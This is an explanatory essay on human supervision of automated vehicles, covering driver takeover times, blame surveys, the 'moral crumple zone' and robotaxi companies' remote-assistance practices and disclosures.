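| 30 seconds | 417 m | 833 m |

The distance left for braking or steering is:

> distance left = speed × (notice − takeover time)

An average driver takes 2.72 seconds to respond. With four seconds' notice at 100 km/h, that driver starts braking about 36 metres from the obstacle. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 48 metres to stop a car from that speed, so the car would reach the obstacle at about 51 km/h. With ten seconds' notice, even a driver who takes eight seconds to respond can stop in time.

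In four seconds, then, a driver can brake or steer into a lane they already know is empty, but they can't check whether a motorcyclist is coming up behind and compare the risk to the motorcyclist with the risk to their own passengers. What people say they would choose in a dilemma doesn't reliably predict what they would do in four seconds.

Ten seconds is enough time for a simple moral choice. If the driver understands the situation again within six seconds, as drivers usually did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, they have about four seconds to decide whether to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry or stop behind it. Slowing down first gives them longer, if nobody is close behind.

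The driver has about half a minute behind the parked van, which is enough time to consider the line, the cyclist's comfort and the siren. But the driver may be watching a film, and a Level 3 car that can lawfully wait behind the cyclist may never issue a takeover request to make them look up.

A close pass gives a supervisor much less time. Suppose a Level 2 car at 40 km/h is catching up with a cyclist riding at 18 km/h. The driver can't tell that the car will leave too little room until it fails to move over, perhaps 15 metres behind the cyclist. At a closing speed of 22 km/h, the car covers that gap in about 2.5 seconds. A driver who is watching closely could steer away in time, but one with an average takeover time could not. Cautious drivers may take over well before reaching every cyclist, but then the automation does little for them.

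### Feeling in control and being in control

Researchers at Delft University of Technology compared drivers' behaviour with their own accounts in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, published in May 2026. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, mostly from the university, wore a virtual-reality headset and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. The car kept to 50 km/h and helped with the steering. In every automated trial it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to correct it.

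The researchers tested two ways of dividing the steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the wheel together, so the driver can feel where the automation is steering. In traded control, the automation steers until the driver turns the wheel firmly enough to take over, and it gradually resumes after the driver lets go. After each trial, drivers rated statements on a scale from 1 to 10, including that they had sufficient control and that the car understood their intentions.

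Shared control did better on several measures. Drivers reacted to the failure 1.33 standard deviations faster, a large difference. Their safety margin from the motorcyclist, measured by time-to-collision, increased by only 0.35 standard deviations. As with the surgical console, faster reactions did not bring an equally large gain in safety.

Drivers' ratings matched their behaviour on one point. The more a driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The car was following a pre-recorded path and did not understand any of the drivers. The feeling came from how smoothly the steering worked, so a maker could probably produce it without making the car more responsive to the driver's reasons.

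Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported feeling more in control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like control than an early, small one. Of the 15 links they had predicted between behaviour and ratings, one held, one was reversed and 13 had no clear support.

Drivers also rated themselves as responsible under both kinds of steering. A questionnaire might therefore suggest that a driver who reacts too late feels answerable in the way tracing requires. The researchers present the study mainly as a trial of their method, because the participants were few and similar and the automation was simplified. Still, the reversed result is a good reason not to treat drivers' feeling of control as proof that they have it.

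### Remote operators

Remote operators have to understand a scene they were not watching, with fewer cues than someone in the car. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment on controlling automated vehicles at road works, lists the missing sounds and physical sensations among the difficulties, along with delay, which varies in real fleets.

Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham (2024), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle*, had 148 people drive remotely through a simulated city, using a camera either at a driver's eye level or on the roof. With the better view from the roof, they finished most tasks faster and found the work less demanding and frustrating, but they had just as many collisions.

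Touch signals may help operators keep track of events. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested people monitoring automated ground and aerial vehicles. Touch signals, alone or with visual ones, improved awareness compared with visual signals alone, without adding to workload. However, participants rated their own awareness, and the Delft results suggest that such ratings should be checked against what people do.

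According to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, extra information about the scene can overload operators, while a shift with very few requests may make them less vigilant. Giving each operator more cars would fill the quiet periods, but requests would then overlap. For this reason, *Introducing ROADS* tests operators with parallel requests. It also raises the question of how many colleagues must step in when one vehicle needs an operator's full attention.

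Suppose one person covers ten cars and each car needs two minutes of help once an hour (these figures are invented). That person is busy for only 20 minutes of the hour, but about one request in three will arrive while they are helping another car. If one of those requests comes from a car blocking an ambulance, the ambulance may wait a minute or more before anyone looks at the request.

### From the simulator to the road

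Simulator studies can make drivers look better or worse than they are. Volunteers know that researchers are watching and that something will happen. The Delft team told its drivers that the system might make mistakes and that "you need to intervene when it behaves unsafely". Schnebelen and colleagues let theirs practise handovers beforehand. The meta-analysis found that drivers take over faster once they have done it before, so a person who gets a first request after three uneventful months will probably be slower. A few minutes of automated driving also cannot build the trust that comes from months of it.

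Other features of simulator studies exaggerate how badly people take over. A virtual crash hurts nobody, some participants have barely learned how the simulated car handles, and researchers often choose hard scenarios because easy ones would not separate good drivers from bad ones. Liang and colleagues discuss a set of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, where the average takeover time was only 1.14 seconds. But the figures came from manufacturers, whose drivers were probably trained testers expecting trouble.

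Data from ordinary roads avoid some of these problems. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. These drivers were supervising, at least at that moment. Most simulator studies miss such takeovers because they start timing at an alarm.

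Wang and Zhou also examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the smallest time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. The risk therefore often continues to grow after a person takes control. This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, since they took over because the gap was shrinking, and nobody knows what the system would have done.

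The recordings contain only the occasions when somebody took over, so they leave out cases where a driver should have intervened, such as beside a cyclist, and did not. Many of the drives also came from users of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, who may know more about the technology than most motorists.

### Alerts and driver monitoring

Makers can reply that these are design problems that better alerts and closer monitoring of drivers would solve. The evidence for better alerts is fairly good. In the meta-analysis, drivers took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request or none. A longer warning also helps. Banks and colleagues cite an experiment with 4, 6 and 8 seconds' warning, in which drivers given 8 seconds performed about as well as people who had been driving manually throughout. But nearly half of the drivers in Schnebelen and colleagues'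 study crashed with the same 8 seconds, so the result Banks and colleagues cite probably depends on a simpler scene.

Practice improves awareness more than takeover speed. In Levendovics and colleagues' experiment, awareness scores rose by about 0.27 points with each scenario, from an average of roughly three or four, while takeover times hardly changed. Professional supervisors can learn to compensate for a system's weaknesses. Mukherjee and colleagues describe interviews with 26 safety drivers, who supervise automated cars during testing. These drivers had learned to brake or take over early. Intervening early protects people on the road, but it can hide the flaw from the engineers because the car never makes the mistake.

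Driver monitoring systems use cameras or sensors in the steering wheel to check whether a driver is paying attention. Simple versions are easy to defeat. Mukherjee and colleagues cite interviews with 103 Tesla users, some of whom described getting round the hands-on-wheel check. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool, but none of the experiments above tested whether warnings from such a camera improve takeovers.

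Monitoring could also help the car decide how much notice to give. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. They consider gaze and physical readiness to be among the best-tested predictors. A driver watching a film would get a takeover request earlier than one already watching the road. This would help most with problems the car can detect well in advance, such as the end of a motorway section, but would do little when a lorry changes lanes and reveals a stationary car 100 metres ahead.

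A camera can show that the driver is looking at the road, but not whether they understand what they see. In Levendovics and colleagues' last scenario, the pedestrian was walking safely along the pavement and the alarm was false. Six of the 15 drivers did not identify the automated system as the cause of the emergency.

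## Surveys on using the override and on blame

A driver with enough time and a clear view still has to decide whether to use the override, and may have a personal interest in the outcome. If someone gets hurt, other people decide whom to blame. Researchers study both decisions with surveys in which people read about or watch a fictional emergency, then say what they would do or who was at fault.

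### A cliff or a group of pedestrians

Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, ran two surveys of 250 Korean university students each. One group watched videos of an automated drive and the other read a description. In both surveys, a Level 3 car approaches a fork at 100 km/h, too fast to stop. One road leads off a cliff, which would kill the driver, and pedestrians block the other. The car announces that it will take the cliff road. The students chose whether to leave the car alone, take over and drive off the cliff themselves, or take over and drive into the pedestrians. They then made the same choice for a car that had announced it would drive into the pedestrians.

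The share of students who chose to take over was 88.2% when the car was going to sacrifice the driver and 59.4% when it was going to sacrifice the pedestrians. The counts implied by the published percentages show that some students who took over did not change the car's path.

| Choice | Car heading for the cliff | Car heading for the pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the car alone | 59 | 203 |
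| Take over and drive off the cliff | 202 | 191 |
| Take over and drive into the pedestrians | 239 | 106 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

Of the 261 students who accepted the outcome when the car was heading for the cliff, 77.4% wanted to take over and steer there themselves. Of the 309 who accepted the outcome when the car was heading for the pedestrians, only 34.3% wanted to take over.

Ju and Kim conclude that self-preservation makes people take control, and that people who are safe themselves would often rather leave the responsibility to the car. The figures fit the point about responsibility well, but self-preservation does not explain the 202 students who took over and drove off the cliff. They may have wanted to make the decision themselves, or hoped that a person at the wheel could still find a way out.

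### When the person with the override is in danger

If drivers did what these students said they would do, about 48% would use the override to hit the pedestrians when the car was programmed to spare them. If the car was programmed to protect the driver, about 38% would use the override to save the pedestrians and die themselves. An override is therefore an unreliable safeguard for other people when the person using it is in danger.

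The car's announced path also influenced the students' choices. The number who chose an outcome in which the pedestrians died rose from 239 to 309 when the car was already heading for them. At least 70 students therefore accepted those deaths only when the car was already on that path. All the students answered the cliff question first, which may have affected their second answer, but the result suggests that many people find it easier to let a car kill someone than to steer it into them.

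In *All things equal* (2025), an interview study of experts on automated vehicles, eight experts maintained that the car should avoid harming bystanders even if that means harming the occupant. They reasoned that the occupant, unlike the bystander, had accepted the risk of travelling.

Ju and Kim suggest that cars could encourage prompt takeovers by telling drivers when they are in danger, and by not announcing the car's intended path when they are safe. That may help if the driver can still prevent the crash altogether. But of the 441 students who took over in their dilemma, either to save or to sacrifice themselves, 239 drove into the pedestrians, so more takeovers could kill more pedestrians. Drivers also have no reason to override the car if they don't know it is about to hit someone.

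On more general questions, about nine in ten of the students wanted an automated car to give control to the driver in an emergency, and about 70% wanted it always to put the driver's safety first. But only 54% thought the driver was responsible if a disagreement between driver and car caused an accident.

A remote assistant does not share the driver's danger, so moving the override out of the car removes this conflict of interest. It may create others, since the assistant works for a company that wants its cars to keep moving. Drivers' interests also matter in more ordinary situations. A driver who is late for a meeting has a reason to squeeze past the cyclist beside the parked van, though Ju and Kim's surveys cannot show how many would.

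### Blame for a late or missing takeover

Drivers might be more careful about whether to use an override if they expect others to hold them responsible. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, investigated whether people take account of what the driver was able to do. They gave each of 250 licensed drivers one of five stories. In every story, a partially automated car drives well for a long time, then meets a situation it cannot handle and asks the driver, Robyn, to take over at once. Robyn does not take over, and the car crashes.

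The stories differed only in Robyn's attention. In one, Robyn is watching the road. In the others, Robyn looks for a podcast, reads the news on the car's screen, wonders what to have for dinner or daydreams about a holiday. Participants rated how aware Robyn was and how able Robyn was to take control, then rated the responsibility of Robyn, the car and the manufacturer from 0 to 100.

Participants rated Robyn as by far the most responsible. In the statistical model, the car scored about 65 points lower than Robyn and the manufacturer about 56 points lower. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take over, but they did not blame the driver less or the manufacturer more because of it. They blamed Robyn about as much for daydreaming as for choosing to read the news.

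Many participants explained that by using the car, Robyn had agreed to supervise it. That is a reasonable argument against someone who decides to read the news, because the decision came before the emergency. It is weaker against someone whose mind wandered during a long, uneventful drive, as research on supervision would lead one to expect. The participants had not read that research, and 201 of them rarely or never drove a partially automated car. Beckers and colleagues leave open whether knowing more would change the participants' answers. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument suggests that such blame is often unfair.

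### Humans and machines making the same mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, compared how much people blame a human and a machine in the same car. One drives while the other monitors and can step in. In the main scenario, the car is heading for a pedestrian, the driver does not swerve, the monitor does not intervene, and the pedestrian dies. American participants rated how blameworthy each was and how far each had caused the death, both from 0 to 100.

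When the human and the machine both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more. A machine driving alone scored 75.6 on blame and causation combined, while a machine that made the same mistake with a human monitor scored 59.5.

The difference in blame between human and machine varied widely across the five studies. It was about 17 points in the first two, 11 when participants read a realistic newspaper report, and 2.6 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will blame drivers and put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve their cars. The national sample gives that worry only weak support, since people in it blamed the machine almost as much as the human.

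In another scenario, the driver was on a safe course and the monitor wrongly steered into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the monitor, whether it was a human or a machine. A person who overrides a car and causes a crash can therefore expect most of the blame.

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed machines more than humans for the same mistake. In two studies, with 198 and 317 people, each participant read several stories about crashes in which the drivers were either all human or all machines. Some situations were simple and some complex. The second study added novel ones, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle.

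Participants blamed all drivers most for mistakes in simple situations, but overall they blamed machines more than human drivers. This does not seem to be because they expected machines to drive better, since those who read about machines thought a mistake was more likely. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, but they did not test this.

The results of Franklin and colleagues and of Awad and colleagues can both hold. Franklin and colleagues compared a machine driving alone with a human driving alone, while Awad and colleagues compared a machine with the human sharing its car. People can blame a lone machine more than a lone human and still shift some of the machine's blame to a human who was supposed to be watching it.

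The way the researchers asked about blame may also affect the answers. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) points out that people who can blame only one party may take the chance to do so, whereas people who rate two parties together may compare them.

### Newer studies

Newer evidence supports parts of both findings. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In the stories, a human and a machine acted independently, with neither supervising the other. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, more blame for one meant less for the other. Perhaps people blame the human more when control of a car is shared partly because the human was supposed to supervise, but the studies did not test this.

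*Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, January 2026) comes closer to the case of the parked van. British participants read about a human-driven or automated car that straddled the centre line to avoid a hazard such as floodwater, a cyclist or a pedestrian stepping out. In the first experiment, with 129 people, the line was broken, which meant drivers could cross it with care. In the second, with 152 people, it was a double solid line that drivers may not cross.

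Participants blamed an automated car more than a human driver for the same illegal manoeuvre, and trusted it less. When the manoeuvre was legal, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was. A robotaxi company that lets its cars cross a solid line for an ambulance can therefore expect harsher criticism than a human driver would face if something goes wrong. That gives the company a reason to make its cars wait, even when crossing would be better.

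### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its maker.

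Beckers and colleagues' results fit this idea closely, because participants kept blaming the driver even when they thought the driver was less able to act. Awad and colleagues' results also fit, but the effect was small in their national sample and did not reduce the blame on a machine that wrongly took over from a human.

The idea applies less well when nobody in the car has any control. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020), 396 people assigned blame for crashes in which a car hit a pedestrian. When the car was fully autonomous, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, also found that people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because they saw the humans as having less control.

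*Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 people, comparing the owner of a fully automated car, a robotaxi passenger and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. Participants assigned some responsibility to occupants of fully automated cars even though the occupants could not control the cars, partly because participants expected them to foresee possible harm.

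People may blame occupants who have a professional role more than those merely sitting in the car. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about an ambulance that would drive itself without anyone needing to touch the wheel or pedals. Asked who would be most responsible for a crash on a non-emergency trip, 21 chose the crew on board, eight the system or its manufacturer, and five the fire department. The answers for emergency trips were similar.

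These respondents were blaming people like themselves. The sample is tiny, and the questionnaire did not describe the crash or what the crew could have done about it, so some respondents may have imagined a crew member who could have intervened. Still, the result suggests that professionals may accept responsibility for a machine because the job is theirs, whether or not they control it. One respondent refused to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash.

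Blame can also move to somebody other than the operator. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a scam that used a cloned voice. At first, 36% put some of the fault on the AI system. The researchers then told the jurors that the system was not a legal person and could not be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share of the blame moved to its user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

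None of those cases involved a car, so the percentages may not apply to driverless cars. But a jury that cannot blame a robotaxi's software might put some of that blame on the injured cyclist rather than the company.

On this evidence, the moral crumple zone is a fair description of people whose job is to watch an automated system, but a poorer one of passengers. For a robotaxi, that person may be a remote assistant. Beckers and colleagues and Awad and colleagues asked only about humans inside the car, so we can only guess how much people would blame an assistant. A company that hires assistants to make its cars safer may also gain someone to blame, which is a reason to ask how much each assistant can see and do.

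### What people say and what they do

The answers from Ju and Kim's students are poor evidence of how often drivers would steer into pedestrians. The students had no time limit, knew what each choice would lead to and risked nothing, whereas a driver on the road may have four seconds, will not know whether the pedestrians are about to jump out of the way, and may brake without considering either option. Nearly 30% of the students had no driving licence, and their average age was 23. Their answers show what they think a person should do, or what they would like to think they would do.

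The difference between the students' answers to the two questions is more informative than either percentage alone, because the same students answered both under the same artificial conditions. They were much more willing to take over when their own lives were at stake. Personal danger probably affects real drivers too, though the survey cannot show by how much.

Using hypothetical cases is less of a problem for studies of blame. Awad and colleagues note that hypothetical and real responses differ mostly when people predict their own actions, and less clearly when they judge somebody else's. Reading a news report about a crash is also much like reading an invented story. But real reports can include a victim's photograph, a company's statement and other people's opinions, and a juror hears evidence for days. The surveys are therefore a reasonable guide to people's first reactions, but less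 so to verdicts.

Surveys also cannot show who deserves blame. A court convicted the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash, but neither that conviction nor the average answer to a survey shows how much control the driver had.

### Public preferences as rules for cars

The best-known survey in this field is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. Visitors saw pictures of a driverless car that was about to kill one of two groups and chose which group it should spare. Each set of 13 dilemmas varied features such as the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the people, and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected about 40 million decisions from around the world. Despite its size, the sample does not represent any country's population, because visitors chose to take part.

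The main dispute is over what to do with such answers. One argument for using them is that people have to share the road with these cars and may reject ones whose behaviour they find shocking. Legislators also need to know where a rule will be unpopular so that they can explain it. The argument against using them is that a widely held preference can be unjust. For example, many visitors to the Moral Machine favoured people of higher social status. Preferences also differed between regions, so a designer would have to decide whose to follow.

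Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected the common survey preference for sacrificing one uninvolved person to save several others. Awad and colleagues quote the commission's rule that "it is also prohibited to offset victims against one another".

Surveys may be more useful for everyday trade-offs, such as how long a car should wait behind a cyclist before overtaking. People know what such delays are like and have to put up with them. But most respondents will probably be drivers or passengers more often than cyclists, and a majority vote on how much room to leave when overtaking could give cyclists less than they need.

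## What companies disclose about remote assistance

Whether a remote assistant deserves any blame for a crash depends on what that person could see and what they could make the car do. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from the companies. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven American developers: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Interiano (2026) gives the usual position in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Aurora's remote specialists offer its driverless trucks "information or advice", and a truck acts on it only if its automated driving system finds a safe way to do so.

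### One request, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car approaching roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. Together with the letters to Markey, it gives a fairly complete picture of a request:

1. The car detects the cones, but its software is unsure which lane they close. Waymo's cars sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed.
2. The car slows or stops if necessary. Motional's cars typically stop before asking. Waymo's keep working on the problem, and usually solve it before anyone answers.
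3. The system sends the question to a free agent who has certification for that type of request. The agent sees live video from the outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The agent answers that the cones close the right lane, for example. In harder cases the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.
5. The ADS checks the answer against its surroundings, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
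6. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car.

Waymo told Markey in a letter that transmission and thinking together take "a matter of seconds" on average. The letter cites a video in which a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross into its path. If advice does not get a car moving, the company may have to send someone to retrieve it.

Waymo's agents do not watch cars for signs of trouble, so the car has to start this process. If the software accepts a 60-centimetre gap beside a cyclist, it sends no question and no agent sees the pass.

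### What the companies would not say

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, March 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to say how often their staff help the cars. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said it was not material to judging the software, which resolves most requests itself. May Mobility said the numbers could mislead because companies measure remote help differently.

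Both companies have a point about the raw number of requests. But Markey also asked what share of sessions changes the car's plan, which would show how much the cars depend on human judgement. No company answered that question either. Motional came closest to a useful figure, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. These percentages show what the staff help with, but not how often they help.

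Waymo's other figures at least set a ceiling. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts about 70 agents on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week:

> 70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 hours a week
>
> 11,760 hours ÷ 400,000 rides = about 106 seconds a ride

Those 106 seconds per ride include idle time, checks on whether a car is clean and work after collisions. That is too little time for Waymo's staff to supervise every trip from start to finish, but if a typical request took 20 seconds, they could answer five on every ride. The published figures therefore don't show whether a car asks for help on every trip or once a week.

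Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad, and about half of its agents work in the Philippines. Markey's office considers this a safety risk, partly because those agents hold Philippine driving licences, which California accepts. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules and leaves complex work, such as responding to collisions, to a team in the United States.

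The office's main example of bad advice does not support its concern about overseas staff. The office asks whether the agent who gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin held a US licence. But that agent was in Michigan, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the federal accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board.

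*Remote Back Seat Operators* is a critic's report, published while Markey was preparing a bill to regulate remote staff. Its figures come from the companies' letters and follow-up messages, not from independent measurements. It is reliable on what the companies declined to answer, but its conclusions about danger need more support. Some local politicians also want rules. In November, a revised bill in Washington, DC, proposed letting the city limit remote operators' hours and set how many vehicles each could cover (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*).

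### Half a second at 50 km/h

Four companies told Markey's office how long a message typically takes to travel one way between the car and the remote desk. The last two columns below are calculated from those times, assuming messages take equally long in both directions unless the company said otherwise.

| Company | One-way delay | Round trip | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 200–280 ms | 3–4 m |
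| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | 300 ms | 4 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the desk, 80 ms back | 380 ms | 5 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms | 6 m |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | 500 ms | 7 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds one way, and Zoox's was 333.

A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres during a 500-millisecond signal round trip to a remote agent, and another 56 metres if the agent takes four seconds to look at the scene and answer. At that speed, the car would reach a child who steps out 20 metres ahead in less than a second and a half.

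A faster connection would make little difference. Moving every overseas job to the United States would cut the distance the car travels before the agent responds by less than 3 metres, and the car would still travel 56 metres while the agent thinks. Waymo accepts in its letter that remote assistance is not designed for avoiding collisions and that the ADS has to brake or swerve by itself, so a remote agent cannot make any moral choice an emergency involves.

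A half-second delay hardly matters when the car is stopped, because the agent can look around, rewind the video and answer while the car waits. The scene may change in the meantime, so the ADS checks the answer again before moving. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote *driving* dangerous, but concedes that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote *assistance*.

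A shortage of available agents can cause much longer delays. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes such delays during the San Francisco blackout that December. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

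Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote agents handle each car separately. An agent can give a sensible answer for one car without seeing which car needs to move to let an ambulance through.

Waymo had used human checks as a precaution since the early days of its service. After these checks caused delays across a city, Waymo left more of the decision to the software. It gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", presumably with fewer requests for confirmation.

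### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). At 10 mph, the car would travel about 2 metres during a half-second delay.

Low speed limits the damage from a mistake but does not prevent one. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports at least two crashes in Austin while operators were driving remotely. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a third, in May 2026, when an operator helping a car out of a dead-end road in Houston drove it into a tree stump. Nobody outside Tesla can tell whether three crashes is a lot without knowing how often its staff drive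 remotely.

Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder, at 2 mph and with the steering at fixed angles. As of February, Waymo had used it only in training.

### Questions of fact and requests for permission

How much moral judgement an agent can exercise depends largely on what the car asks.

| What the car asks for | Example | Who weighs the reasons |
|---|---|---|
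| A fact | Is this a school bus with active signals? | The software, using rules that engineers chose |
| An interpretation | Which lane do these cones close? | Mostly the software |
| Approval of a plan | May the car change lanes twice to get round a blocked pick-up area? | The agent, within limits set by the software |
| A new path | How can the car make room for a lorry on a narrow street? | The agent, within limits set by the software |

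Engineers decide in advance what the car will do after each answer to a yes-or-no question about a fact. The remote agent decides only whether a school bus's signals are on, not whether passing the bus is acceptable. A wrong answer can still put a child in danger, but it is a mistake of perception.

A request for approval can leave a remote agent to decide whether an exception is justified. May Mobility's staff can approve driving outside a car's "pre-approved driving behavior". Waymo's 2024 account describes a blocked, narrow street where a lorry needed to get through. An agent guided the Waymo car to make more room, apparently by using a private driveway, which Waymo's cars do not usually drive across. The agent had to judge, much as a considerate driver would, that briefly using somebody's driveway was better than blocking the street.

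Suppose the car behind the parked van sends a remote agent the question "Is this van parked?" The agent says yes, and the software plans to wait for the cyclist. The agent may have noticed the ambulance in the rear camera but can't report it by answering that question. If the car instead requests permission to cross the solid line, the agent has to consider the cyclist, the view ahead and the siren. Zoox says its tool conveys sound as well as visual data from the car's sensors, which would help. Motional's agents receive data from the outside cameras and sensors but no sound from inside the car.

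Companies' performance measures may discourage remote agents from thinking for long. Waymo measures correctness and handling time, while Motional's measures include the time taken to connect and resolve a request. Measuring speed is reasonable when a stopped car is holding up traffic, but it gives an agent with a queue of requests a reason to choose the answer that ends the session soonest. Correctness is also easier to score when the question is about cones than when it is about crossing a solid line.

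### Whether the car can refuse bad advice

According to Markey's office, every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Tesla's published letter is less explicit than the others. It describes connection checks and limits on speed and acceleration, but does not plainly say the car would reject a bad instruction.

The assurance is believable when the car can detect the danger itself, as with the cyclist in Waymo's video. It is much less convincing when the car requests help because it can't interpret what it has detected. If the car can't tell whether a bus has its signals on, it has little to check the agent's answer against. In Austin, the agent answered that the signals were not on, and the car drove past the bus.

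A company could send such questions to two agents and keep the car stopped unless they agreed. That would catch some careless answers, but it would require more staff, and both agents might misread the same poor image. Either way, a car that rejects only advice that would cause a collision may still accept advice that is inconsiderate or illegal.

### Koopman's disappearing driver

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, argues that remote assistance lets companies avoid responsibility for human mistakes. The argument starts from an imaginary shuttle that follows a fixed route and only has to stop and go at traffic lights. The company then changes it in stages:

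1. A driver on board accelerates through a red light and causes a crash. The driver is responsible.
2. The driver moves to a remote desk with a video feed and the same pedals.
3. Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
4. Software takes over most of the decisions. If it is unsure about a light, the shuttle stops and asks someone in a call centre whether the light is red or green. When that person presses "go", the shuttle goes.
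5. The company leaves the technology alone but renames this person a "remote assistant", who only gives advice.

Someone who wrongly presses "go" in the final stage causes the crash in much the same way as the driver on board did. Koopman finds no stage at which the person obviously stops being a driver, except in job title. He describes a similar real case in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command, and a moped rider fell, though no injuries were reported.

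The assistant's title affects how victims can claim compensation. Someone hit by a careless driver can sue for negligence, and can often sue the driver's employer too. If the assistant does not count as a driver, the victim may have to bring a product liability claim and show that the software was defective. Koopman considers such claims more expensive and harder to win. If the assistant gave the software a wrong answer, the software may still have worked as designed. In that case, the assistant was only advising, the software is not a legal person, and the company can say its product had no defect.

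Koopman is an engineer and does not present this as legal analysis, but Susanna Gallun, a lawyer at the University of Texas at Austin, supports part of it. She told Yoshida in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* that laws naming the ADS as the driver leave remote assistance in a "gray zone". In Texas, where the ADS is the operator, product liability and claims against the company replace ordinary claims against a driver. Alabama treats someone who remotely operates a commercial vehicle as its operator, so that person can be sued for negligence, just as a driver in the cab can.

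### The industry's reply

The companies answer that the automated driving system is the driver throughout, because it controls the steering and brakes, checks every suggestion from remote staff and can refuse it. Changing Lanes, a newsletter, compares remote assistance to air traffic control, because the staff guide the vehicle but do not steer it. The comparison partly weakens the companies' position, since a controller who sends an aircraft onto an occupied runway still bears responsibility even though the pilot was flying.

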